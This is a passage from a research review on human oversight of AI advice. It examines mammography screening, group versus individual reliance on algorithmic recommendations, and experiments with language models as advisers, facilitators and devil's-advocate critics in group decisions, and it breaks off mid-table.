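The radiologists rarely accepted a false flag from the AI. Of the 1,886 flags raised by the AI alone, at most 67 led to the recall of a woman in whom doctors found no cancer, compared with 254 of the 1,858 raised by one radiologist alone. Readers in MASAI also often rejected the AI's strongest warnings. The investigators had told them to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1 percent of the total, unless the finding was obviously false, but the readers recalled only 38.9 percent of that group.

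Wrongly dismissed flags are harder to count, because women who are not recalled do not have further tests. In the discussion, the radiologists dismissed 1,800 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. If one in 100 of those women had cancer, the radiologists missed 18 cancers, nearly as many as the 19 they found by accepting a flag.

The higher share of cancers among the AI's recalls does not show that radiologists were too sceptical. Suppose the AI flags 20 obvious cancers and 1,800 harmless specks that any radiologist can recognize. Radiologists who recalled only the 20 cancers would have a low recall rate, and all their recalls would be cancers, but they would have no reason to change anything. To show that radiologists were too sceptical, researchers need to know how many cancers were among the dismissed cases, especially the borderline ones.

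Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists rely less on the AI than on a colleague. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they also acknowledge that images flagged by the AI may contain less obvious signs of cancer, and they plan to check which women later developed interval cancers. Symptoms may also be part of the explanation. A Swedish woman who reports a lump at screening can be recalled even if her mammogram looks normal, and in MASAI's control group 17.5 percent of recalls were for symptoms. An AI given only the images would not flag these women, so women flagged by radiologists would be recalled more often, and a smaller share of them would have cancer.

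The difference also complicates ScreenTrustCAD's main result. In estimating how many cancers one radiologist and the AI would have found, the researchers included cancers in women who were recalled after all three readers had flagged them. Without the second radiologist, only the AI and one radiologist would have flagged these women, and women with that combination of flags were recalled less than half as often after discussion. Many of the 137 cancers were probably obvious enough for recall anyway. But if even a few of the recalls depended on the second radiologist's support, one radiologist with AI would have found fewer cancers than the researchers estimated.

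In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) separately varied the source of a flag and whether readers knew that source. Four radiologists each reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see marks from a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, but were told which only half the time. The marks looked the same in either case. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

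When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI rather than a human. Most of the difference came from false alarms. The second readers may have been more critical of the AI because they had seen a summary of its typical mistakes beforehand and because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers. They corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21 percent of those about benign masses, so they too were more likely to accept a convincing error.

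Second readers found it easier to remove a false mark, which showed them where to look, than to find a cancer the first reader had missed. They corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. These figures count each breast separately and combine the results for AI and human first readers.

Telling second readers who had done the first reading increased the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6 to 19.1 percent. These seem to be percentages of all readings, not of the first reader's errors, because the reported statistical test result fits 440 readings in each group. The figures therefore show that disclosure helped, but not what proportion of errors the second readers caught.

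The second readers also dismissed 13 correct cancer marks, all from the AI. The final sensitivity was 85.2 percent after an AI first reader and 90.7 percent after a human one. Without the 13 dismissals, the sensitivity after an AI first reader would have been about 92 percent.

Distrust of AI cannot fully explain these dismissals, because in six of the 13 cases the radiologist didn't know the mark came from an AI. Most of the cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, which supports the idea that AI flags mark less obvious signs. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that badly sized boxes and the AI's many false alarms may also have contributed. If so, improving the marks and reducing false alarms would help more than telling radiologists to trust the AI more.

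## Whether groups follow AI advice more than individuals do

Two experiments compared groups with individuals and found opposite results. Groups predicting whether defendants would reoffend accepted more of an AI's wrong advice than individuals did, while teams solving logic puzzles seem to have accepted less of it. Radiologists who discuss flagged mammograms dismiss most of the flags that only the AI has raised, but the screening studies don't show whether a radiologist deciding alone would dismiss as many.

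Research on human advice gives a reason to expect the second result.

### How pairs use other people's advice

In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Minson and Mueller had people estimate percentages, such as the share of households that own a pet, either alone or in pairs. Everyone then saw the estimates of another person or pair and could revise their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, 252 people took part.

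Psychologists measure how far people move towards advice as a fraction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pair first guesses 40 percent, sees advice of 60 percent and settles on 46 percent, it has moved 6 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the pair ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means it adopted the advice completely.

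Individuals gave advice an average weight of about 0.32, and pairs gave it about 0.20. Pairs were also more confident in their first estimates, and Minson and Mueller think this is why they gave advice less weight. The pairs' final estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had given advice as much weight as individuals did.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected that pairs have good reason to give advice less weight than individuals do. If all opinions are independent and equally accurate, the best estimate is their average. A person with one piece of advice has two opinions to average, so the advice should get a weight of 1/2. A pair has two opinions of its own, so the same advice should get a weight of 1/3. Pairs should therefore give advice two thirds of the weight that individuals give it, which is roughly what they did.

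Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that a pair's estimate should not count as two independent opinions when its members talk before either has settled on a number. Their pairs' first estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 when the estimates of two people who had worked apart were averaged. They calculated that pairs should have given an individual's advice a weight of about 0.53.

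The three critics then ran their own experiments, with a total of 303 pairs and 194 individuals. In every experiment, the weight that pairs gave to advice was close to two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it.

| Experiment | Weight given by individuals | Two thirds of that | Weight given by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

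In the second and third experiments, half of the pairs wrote down separate estimates before talking. On Minson and Mueller's original questions, across all three experiments, individuals' first estimates were off by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Pairs who started talking at once were off by 15.3, and pairs who had first estimated separately by 14.2. Yet both kinds of pair gave about the same weight to advice. People seem to assume that two people judge better than one without noticing how independent their judgments are. Two colleagues who have both read an AI's answer before they talk could make the same mistake and treat their agreement as two independent opinions.

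The two-thirds rule applies to an adviser who is as accurate as each member of the pair. Suppose instead that an AI's average squared error is a quarter of a person's, and that all errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. The best weight on the AI's advice is 0.80 for an individual and 0.67 for a pair. As the aid becomes more accurate, a pair has less reason to discount its advice more than an individual does.

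In all these experiments, pairs received the advice after they had reached a joint estimate. In a 2011 online discussion of Minson and Mueller's study, Minson expected advice given beforehand to act more like an anchor, a starting value that pulls later estimates towards it. Many AI tools show their advice at the start.

### Groups predicting reoffending

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Participants read short profiles of real defendants, with details such as age, race, criminal history and current charge, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Each profile appeared next to a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk algorithm that several US states have used.

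Everyone first practised alone on eight cases and learned the true outcomes. Then 93 people judged six more cases alone, while 92 groups judged six together in an online chatroom. A group could move on only when all its members selected the same prediction. Each correct prediction earned 40 cents.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 53% | 68% |
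| Rejected correct recommendations | 37% | 24% |
| Made correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The reported test implies that groups accepted between about 5 and 25 percentage points more of the wrong advice than individuals did. The difference in accuracy is not significant, and the data are compatible with groups being from about 4 points worse to 9 points better.

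Accuracy barely changed because the algorithm was right in only 56.7 percent of cases. Over 100 cases, the groups' greater compliance would produce about seven more correct predictions when the algorithm was right and six or seven more mistakes when it was wrong. If the algorithm had been right 90 percent of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have been about 10 percentage points more accurate than individuals.

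This is a bad habit for people whose job is to catch the aid's errors. These groups caught 32 percent of the wrong recommendations, significantly fewer than the 47 percent that individuals caught. Skitka's crews and the Berlin pairs did not do significantly worse than individuals. If two people each caught 47 percent independently and either could reject the advice, together they would have caught 72 percent. Even a majority vote among three such people would have caught about 46 percent.

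### What happened in the chats

Many groups began with the algorithm's answer. Some members opened the discussion by agreeing with it, and others cited it to support a view they had reached from the profile. Some groups never mentioned it.

Other groups used the algorithm to break a tie. In one chat, one member leaned towards predicting that a man charged with stealing a car would reoffend, another thought he wouldn't, and a third wrote, "let's just go with the machine." In another group, a member objected that the defendant's only earlier offence was a juvenile one, and the others agreed to overrule the algorithm. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow the AI when their members have weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when someone disagrees strongly. They give examples of these patterns but do not count how often they occur.

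A rough calculation shows how much tie-breaking could matter. The researchers planned groups of three, but some members dropped out or were inactive, leaving 49 groups of three and 43 groups of two. Suppose each member judged the advice as individuals did, groups of three followed their majority, and pairs that disagreed always went with the algorithm.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
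|---|---|---|
| Individuals (actual) | 53% | 37% |
| Groups of three (calculated) | 54% | 31% |
| Groups of two (calculated) | 78% | 14% |
| All groups (calculated) | 65% | 23% |
| All groups (actual) | 68% | 24% |

These assumptions reproduce the groups' results almost exactly, without assuming that anyone became more trusting or less careful. If they are right, nearly all of the extra overreliance came from the two-person groups, and a group of three would accept about as much wrong advice as one person. Chiang and colleagues don't report the results by group size, but their data could settle whether this is true.

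One of their exploratory findings counts against this explanation. They used an earlier set of cases to measure how much each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. The 13 groups whose members differed most in this respect agreed with the algorithm 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other 79. If groups used the algorithm as a tiebreaker, those 13 should have followed it more, because people who think differently should disagree more often. But 13 groups are too few to decide between the two accounts.

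### Confidence, credit and fairness

Group members were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the algorithm, with average ratings of 4.09 and 3.81 out of 5, though the difference is barely significant (p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of groups, but it could also be a side effect of how groups decide. If a group overrules the algorithm only when someone feels sure, it drops its less confident objections, which raises the average confidence of those that remain.

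After learning the outcomes, participants divided the credit or blame among everyone involved, including the algorithm. On a scale where 1 is an equal share, group members gave the algorithm 0.96 for correct decisions and individuals gave it 0.89. Group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed it for wrong decisions, so there is little sign that groups accepted more bad advice because they planned to blame the algorithm. The test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave several and group members had discussed the same cases, so the difference in credit is less certain than it appears.

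Groups were also more even in their accuracy for Black and White defendants. They predicted correctly for 56.9 percent of Black defendants and 58.7 percent of White ones, while individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones. This is surprising, since the groups relied more on an algorithm that, in these cases, wrongly labelled Black defendants as future offenders four times as often as White ones. The accuracy gap was one of several fairness measures, and most of the others showed no significant difference.

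### How far the reoffending result can be trusted

The experiment is fairly large, with 92 groups, but its comparison of groups with individuals is imperfect. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 were originally meant to join a group but did not find one. They may differ from the people who found a group, for instance in when they logged on. Reassuringly, the two conditions did not differ significantly on the practice cases. Repeating the analysis without these 22 people would be a simple further check.

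The software also removed inactive people from groups. Someone who clicks at random accepts about half of all advice, so removing such people could slightly raise a group's agreement with the algorithm.

A more serious problem is that groups saw the recommendation twice, because their chatroom always opened with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated it. Individuals had no chatroom. Some of the groups' extra reliance could come from this message, which would have been easy to show to individuals too.

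The task was also close to guesswork, since people in a pilot study got 47.5 percent of the same cases right without the algorithm. A group had little chance of spotting a wrong recommendation because the profile seldom contained anything that contradicted it. When a gauge plainly contradicts an aid's message, as in Skitka's simulator, one observant member has much better evidence to show the others.

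The participants were anonymous laypeople who met once. Parole officers who know each other and will have to explain their decisions might behave differently.

### Teams solving logic puzzles

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave master's students 19 logic puzzles. The students believed they were using a chatbot like ChatGPT, but the researchers had written its answers in advance. The answers to the first nine puzzles were correct, to win the students' trust, and six of the last ten were wrong.

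Everyone first worked on each puzzle alone for one minute and gave an answer. Then 22 people saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to consider it before giving a final one. The others worked in teams of four. AI-first teams saw the AI's answer and discussed it for two minutes. Group-first teams discussed the puzzle for one minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to reconsider. The researchers report six teams, but their error counts and statistical tests fit seven, with three AI-first and four group-first.

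| | Correct before seeing the AI's answer | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Not reported | 69% |
| AI-first teams | 58% | 79% |
| Group-first teams | 50% from combined private answers, 58% after discussion | 75% |
| The AI alone | – | 68% |

Natali and colleagues measure automation bias as how often people who were right at first switch to a wrong answer after wrong advice. They report that it was significantly lower for people in teams than for individuals, and lower still in group-first teams, which also rejected more correct advice. They plot these rates but don't give the figures. Seven teams received wrong advice only 42 times in total and were initially right in perhaps half of those cases, so the team rates are based on about 20 decisions.

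The teams' final scores are not much stronger evidence. Overall, teams solved 77 percent of the puzzles, compared with 69 percent for individuals, but the difference could be due to chance. AI-first teams scored four points higher than group-first teams, but this could also be due to chance, and the group-first teams had half as much time to consider the advice. Natali and colleagues suggest that talking first may commit a team to its own view. The teams' behaviour fits this suggestion, but a lack of time could also explain it.

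Natali and colleagues' own counts do not support their conclusions that discussion with peers is the most powerful way to improve performance and that groups outperform individuals even when the individuals have AI. In the four group-first teams, discussion reduced the number of errors from 38 to 32, and the minute with the AI then reduced it to 19. Before seeing the AI's answers, these teams solved 58 percent of the puzzles, while individuals with AI solved 69 percent.

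The experiment is therefore weak evidence that teams resist wrong advice better than individuals, and no evidence that they need advice less.

### Trivia teams

Teams can reject wrong advice very reliably when they already know the answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. On some questions, a team agreed on its own guess, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer. The teams made 1,440 such decisions.

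The teams' first guesses were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for an AI picked at random. When teams were right at first, they switched to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7 percent of cases. They missed only 3.9 percent of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI.

The 1.7 percent is not comparable with the 68 percent for groups predicting reoffending, because it leaves out every case in which the team had no correct answer to abandon. In about half of their decisions, the players had no answer or weren't confident in it, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time. The AI was right in 73.4 percent of these cases. Teams therefore accepted a wrong AI answer in roughly 13 percent of all decisions because they had nothing better. These cases also count as overreliance under the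 broader definition.

Agreement between sources could mislead the teams. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned correct guesses more than 10 percent of the time. When one AI repeated a team's wrong guess, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time.

Gor and colleagues' tournament shows that skilled teams can use AI advice well. It had no condition in which a player used the AIs without teammates, so a skilled individual might do just as well.

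### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain why groups relied more on the AI in one and apparently less in another.

| Possible explanation | Reoffending groups | Puzzle teams | Trivia teams | Did any of the experiments vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment before the advice | None required | Everyone answered alone; four teams also agreed on an answer | The team agreed on a guess | Partly, in the puzzle experiment |
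| Answers that members can prove | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Expertise | Online workers | Students | Experienced players | Not by random assignment |
| Accuracy of the AI | 57% | 68% | 59% for a randomly chosen AI | No |
| Need to agree | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The most plausible explanation is whether the groups had made a judgment before they saw the advice. In the research on human advice, pairs already had an estimate to defend, and they moved less toward the advice than individuals did. The puzzle teams had also answered before seeing the AI's answer, while many of the groups predicting reoffending started from the algorithm's answer. The lower automation bias of group-first teams also fits, but with only seven teams it adds little evidence. Everyone in the puzzle experiment answered alone before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment doesn't test the arrangement that Chiang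 and colleagues used. A direct test would repeat their experiment and have half of the individuals and half of the groups commit to a prediction before seeing the algorithm's.

Provable answers should help groups more than individuals. Someone who works out why a number doesn't belong in a series can show the others, but nobody can prove that a stranger won't reoffend. If each of four people had a 30 percent chance of spotting a wrong answer and could always convince the rest, the team would catch 76 percent of the AI's errors. But discussion alone removed only six of the group-first teams' 38 errors, so either few members had the right answer or those who did often failed to convince the others within a minute. These experiments didn't test how much provable answers matter when groups use AI.

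Expertise affects how much individuals rely on AI advice. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes research in which 70 national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 laypeople did. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants judged material with an AI's suggestions. When they saw only the AI's verdict and it was wrong, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and online participants 75.5 percent. Without suggestions, the two did not differ significantly. Expertise could help explain the trivia teams' caution, but the students solving puzzles were not experts and still seem to have relied on the AI less in teams. Whether expertise changes the difference between groups and individuals remains untested.

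The AI's accuracy probably doesn't explain this. People have more reason to follow a more accurate aid, yet the teams that apparently relied on the AI less had the more accurate one. Its lead over the teams' unaided performance was also larger. Accuracy could still matter in other ways, for instance if groups notice sooner than individuals that an aid has become unreliable.

All three tasks required groups to agree, so the need to agree cannot by itself explain why the results differ, but it may explain why groups in the reoffending task relied on the algorithm more than individuals did. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 428 people used an AI's advice, and some also saw second opinions from peers. These opinions made people rely on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and the effect grew as more peers disagreed with the AI. Participants did not have to reach agreement with the peers.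 Seeing other people's opinions evidently doesn't always make people rely on an AI more, so the pressure to settle on one answer is a more likely explanation for the reoffending result. Researchers could test this by letting groups discuss each case and then having every member answer privately.

The effect of having to agree could also depend on the other differences. A team solving a puzzle can settle a disagreement by working through the logic, but a group predicting reoffending may have only the algorithm to settle it.

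Field evidence doesn't yet resolve the question. *Better Together?* (2025) reports an experiment in which child protection teams, most with four to six members, used an algorithm. The algorithm's benefits seemed greater in larger teams, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference, and the experiment had no individuals for comparison. Because team sizes changed from day to day, researchers could test whether teams used the algorithm to break ties. If a team follows its majority and uses the algorithm only when evenly split, it should follow the algorithm more often with four or six members than with five.

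## Language models in group discussions

In the experiments on reoffending, logic puzzles and trivia, the AI gave groups an answer and they decided whether to accept it. A language model can also join the discussion by asking a quiet member for her view, summarizing what people have said, or arguing against something everyone seems to believe. Researchers have begun to test whether this helps groups make better decisions, but few of their experiments show whether groups catch more of an AI's errors.

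### Adviser, facilitator and critic

An adviser recommends an answer or supplies facts about it. A facilitator manages the discussion without saying which answer is right. A critic objects to a chosen target, such as another system's recommendation or the majority view.

| Role | Example in a meeting about a diagnosis | How the model can mislead the group |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | It suggests pneumonia | The patient has something else |
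| Facilitator | It asks the nurse what she saw overnight | Its summary leaves out or distorts what she said |
| Critic | It asks what speaks against pneumonia | The patient does have pneumonia, and the group changes its mind |

A language model can act as an adviser, a facilitator or a critic in a group discussion, and how well it does in one role is weak evidence about the others. If the model is an adviser, the group has to recognize when its recommended answer is wrong. A facilitator doesn't recommend an answer, so a better decision shows only that members made better use of what they knew. A critic that always objects is right whenever the view it opposes is wrong, so its value depends on how often such views are wrong.

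### A critic that argues against the AI

Groups sometimes ask a member to play devil's advocate and argue against the prevailing view. People often do this unconvincingly because they don't believe their arguments, and they may worry that others will dislike them for it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested whether a language model could take the role instead.

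They used the same task as in their earlier experiment, predicting whether defendants would reoffend. This time 350 people took part, in 120 groups of two or three. The advice came from a model called RiskComp, which the researchers deliberately trained without data on Black defendants who had few previous offences. In the cases the researchers chose, RiskComp was right about 37.5 percent of such defendants and 62.5 percent of the others. Each group judged eight defendants, two of them of the kind missing from the training data, so the advice was wrong about 44 percent of the time.

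Everyone made a prediction alone, saw RiskComp's prediction, discussed the case in a chat and then made a final prediction. The majority's prediction counted as the group's, so members did not have to agree.

The researchers tested four versions of the critic, all using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Two objected to RiskComp's prediction, and two objected to what most members had first predicted. In each pair, one version posted three short objections at the start, and the other replied throughout the chat whenever someone gave a reason for the prediction it opposed. Another 24 groups had no critic.

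Only one critic design, which objected to RiskComp and replied throughout the chat, significantly improved accuracy compared with having no critic. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations. When an outcome can only be right or wrong, one standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points, so the gain was probably no more than about 7 points, or half a case in eight. The confidence interval runs from almost zero to twice that gain.

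Chiang and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as more appropriate reliance on the AI, with groups getting better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The evidence for this is weak. The p value is 0.047, and a standard correction for testing four designs would require one below 0.0125. None of the four critics significantly changed how often groups accepted wrong advice. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp had been trained on. If the critic had worked by exposing RiskComp's errors, it should have helped most with the defendants RiskComp judged least accurately.

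The benefit of a critic might disappear if the aid were more accurate. Suppose a critic makes groups reject 15 more of every 100 wrong recommendations and 5 more of every 100 correct ones. If the aid is wrong 44 percent of the time, groups make about four more correct decisions per 100. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, they make three fewer, because most of the recommendations the critic challenges are now correct.

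The successful critic also made discussions longer and less pleasant. Its groups wrote about 200 more words than groups without a critic, and members rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful. They also rated their own performance lowest of any condition, although they were the most accurate. Some participants stopped responding to a critic that kept repeating itself. Newer models might argue better than GPT-3.5, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of the four designs.

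In the researchers' earlier experiment, groups accepted more wrong advice than individuals did. The later experiment can't show whether a critic closes that gap, because no one judged the eight cases alone with RiskComp.

### Pooling what each member knows

A group can accept a wrong recommendation even when its members together know enough to reject it, because different members know different facts. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which everyone knows some of the facts but only one or a few members know each of the others. Each member's facts favour a wrong option, and members can identify the best option only if they pool what they know.

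*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research experiment, asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In the table, each city's score is the number of facts in its favour minus the number against it.

| | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that any one member has | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
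| All facts together | 6 | 2 | 0 |

If the five members voted before any discussion, they would probably all choose Myloria, although Eldoron is clearly the best. Discussion often fails to correct this because people tend to talk about facts everyone already knows.

In the experiment, 281 groups each had ten minutes to talk in a chat. Some had no help, and some first saw a message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an additional participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, often a request for a particular member to contribute.

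| | No help | Message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, a clear difference. They chose the best city 8 percentage points less often. This drop could be due to chance, but the data make an improvement of more than about 7 points unlikely.

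The last row of the table suggests that sharing facts was not the main obstacle. Among the groups with GPT-4o, the facts members had mentioned favoured Eldoron in 63 percent, but only 23 percent chose it. Groups' choices depended more on the facts about Myloria, which had been everyone's favourite at the start. Members still tended to feel they had done well.

### A facilitator that seemed to improve decisions

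*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from a similar facilitator. In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. The facilitator was GPT-5, which had no information about the candidates' qualities. After each new message, it rated how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, and it posted only when one of these scored highly enough. In some groups everyone saw the same facilitator messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

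All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups with a shared facilitator and 26 of 46 with private facilitators, compared with 15 of 46 with none. The increase from 33 to 57 percent is statistically significant for each kind of facilitator.

However, a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and facilitators more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. If half of the groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, about 80 percent of the groups with one would have done so. Of the unanimous groups, 65 percent would have been right without a facilitator and about 70 percent with one. Nearly all the benefit would then come from members agreeing more often, rather than from unanimous groups being right more often. If more than half of the groups without a facilitator were unanimous, improved accuracy among unanimous groups would explain more of the benefit.

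The information that groups shared is also consistent with this explanation. Six facts about the best candidate were known to only one member. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of these facts without a facilitator, 1.9 with private facilitators and 2.3 with a shared one. Only the increase with a shared facilitator was significant, yet both kinds of facilitator raised the success rate equally. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private facilitators may have helped members act on the facts they did hear.

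The two hidden-profile experiments also differed in members' initial preferences. In the city task, all five members leaned towards the same wrong choice. In the hiring task, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one of the three presumably leaned towards the right one from the start. The hiring groups also had a simple rule that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The models, group sizes and timing of the messages differed too, so these experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

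If everyone reads a wrong recommendation before the discussion, the group's situation is probably more like the city task, because all members start out favouring the same wrong answer. If so, a facilitator that only encourages people to share may do little to expose an aid's errors. Neither experiment tested this, because the facilitators did not recommend any answer that could be wrong.

Neither experiment compared groups with individuals. A fair comparison would give the individual all the group's facts, because a person with only one member's facts would usually have chosen wrongly. Such a comparison matters because an organization that can collect everyone's information in one document may not need a discussion to pool it.

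### Facilitators can influence the outcome

A facilitator may affect a decision without recommending anything. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) report two Google DeepMind studies in which groups of three divided real donations among charities. The first, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared several facilitation strategies with no facilitator.

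Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but it changed the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they thought having one made the discussion more inclusive. Neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed that members took part more equally.

The studies measured agreement, participation and how groups divided the money, and did not compare groups with individuals. Because there was no correct way to divide the money, they cannot show whether the facilitators made decisions worse. They do suggest a risk, which none of them tested, for groups that use one model as both adviser and facilitator. If the model's summaries favour its own recommendation, the discussion and the advice can be wrong for the same reason.

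### An adviser that knows only part of the facts

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave some teams wrong advice in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* In their hidden-profile experiment, 215 students in 81 teams chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Some teams could consult a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which the researchers introduced as a team member called Alex.

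In one condition, Alex had all the facts and recommended the best candidate. In another, Alex replaced the third student and had only that student's facts. These were true but incomplete, and they led it to recommend a wrong candidate. The researchers did not tell students how much Alex knew.

| | Three students, no AI | Three students, AI with all facts | Two students, AI with one member's facts |
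|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Share of the facts not known to everyone that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |

Teams with a well-informed adviser did much better, but this result doesn't measure how well teams catch errors, because the recommendation was right. Only the last column shows how teams responded to wrong advice.

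These teams chose the wrong candidate Alex recommended 41 percent of the time, probably partly by coincidence. Teams without AI chose one of the three wrong candidates 72 percent of the time, an average of about 24 percent for each, so a team that ignored Alex would often have matched its recommendation. With only 22 teams, the true rate behind the 41 percent could be anywhere from about 23 to 61 percent.

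Although these teams rejected the wrong candidate, they chose the best one no more often than teams without AI. In all eight teams that chose the best candidate, at least one student had already preferred that candidate before the discussion. These teams questioned Alex's answers more and trusted it less than teams that had the fully informed version. They may have sensed that something was wrong without working out what Alex didn't know. Doubt is enough if a group only has to ignore a false alarm, but a medical team that rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one.

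The experiment measured teams' decisions, discussions and trust, but nobody used Alex without teammates. One student working with the fully informed version could have asked it for all the facts and counted them, so it is unclear how much the teammates added.

### Checking AI output in student teams

Students may also check a language model's work less when they have teammates. In *Less Deliberate in Teams*, Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 96 students in a data analytics course after three individual assignments and three stages of a team project.

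| Reported by students | Individual assignments | Team assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Used a language model | 84% | 64% |
| Ran tests on its output | 33% | 14% |
| Did not verify its output | 7% | 33% |

This looks like social loafing, but the figures have other possible explanations. The first team assignment was to choose a topic and find data. This required no coding, so students had no code to test, and only 40 percent used a language model for it. In the two later team assignments, which involved coding, 75 and 78 percent used one, not far below the 84 percent for individual work.

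Much of the apparent rise in unverified output may also come from students who had no output to verify. About 34 percent of the responses for team assignments came from students who said they hadn't used a language model, compared with 13 percent for individual assignments. In each case, a similar share said they did not verify anything. A better measure would count only students who had used a model on a coding assignment.

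Even if each student checked less when working in a team, the team as a whole may not have. One member may have tested the code for everyone, and teammates who relied on that would truthfully report running no tests. Nizamani and colleagues compared the same students in individual and team work, but they measured what each person reported doing, not whether the team's final work contained errors or how often the language models were wrong. The study is therefore a reason to investigate whether teams check less, but it isn't yet good evidence that they miss more errors.

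### Better proposals are not evidence of caught errors

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the largest workplace experiment of this kind, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants developed proposals for real product problems, and independent evaluators rated the quality of the proposals.

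Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. This reasonably suggests that AI can replace a colleague when the measure is the rated quality of early product ideas. But a colleague may also notice that the AI has invented a market figure, and the experiment did not measure this. It compared individuals with pairs, as a study of error detection should, but it did not plant errors in the AI's output or report how many false claims people accepted.

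Average proposal quality can rise even if people accept every false claim. Similarly, breast screening with AI can find more cancers overall while readers miss more of the ones the AI overlooks. Evaluators may also miss a false figure and give a flawed proposal a high score.

The experiment separates generating ideas from choosing among them. AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, not how accurately they selected the best ones. Selecting ideas is closer to checking than generating them is, but preferring a promising idea to a dull one is different from recognizing a false claim.

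Researchers could use the same design to study error detection by planting false claims in the AI's answers and counting how many remained in the proposals of individuals and pairs. They would also have to record who removed each claim. A chemist might spot an impossible ingredient and a marketer an invented market figure, so a pair like those at Procter & Gamble might catch considerably more errors than two people with the same training.

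## Combining judgments made before anyone sees the advice

A chemist and a marketer can catch different errors because they know different things. But if both read the AI's answer before forming their own, they may simply agree with it. An organization could instead collect people's judgments first, then combine them with the AI's.

### How shared advice makes errors more alike

Advice can make each person more accurate but a large group less accurate. Suppose people without AI are right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right, and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. People who see its advice are right 90 percent of the time when it is right and 30 percent of the time when it is wrong, which makes them right 78 percent of the time overall. The table shows how often a majority is right if people otherwise judge independently.

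| Group size | Nobody sees the advice | Everyone sees the advice |
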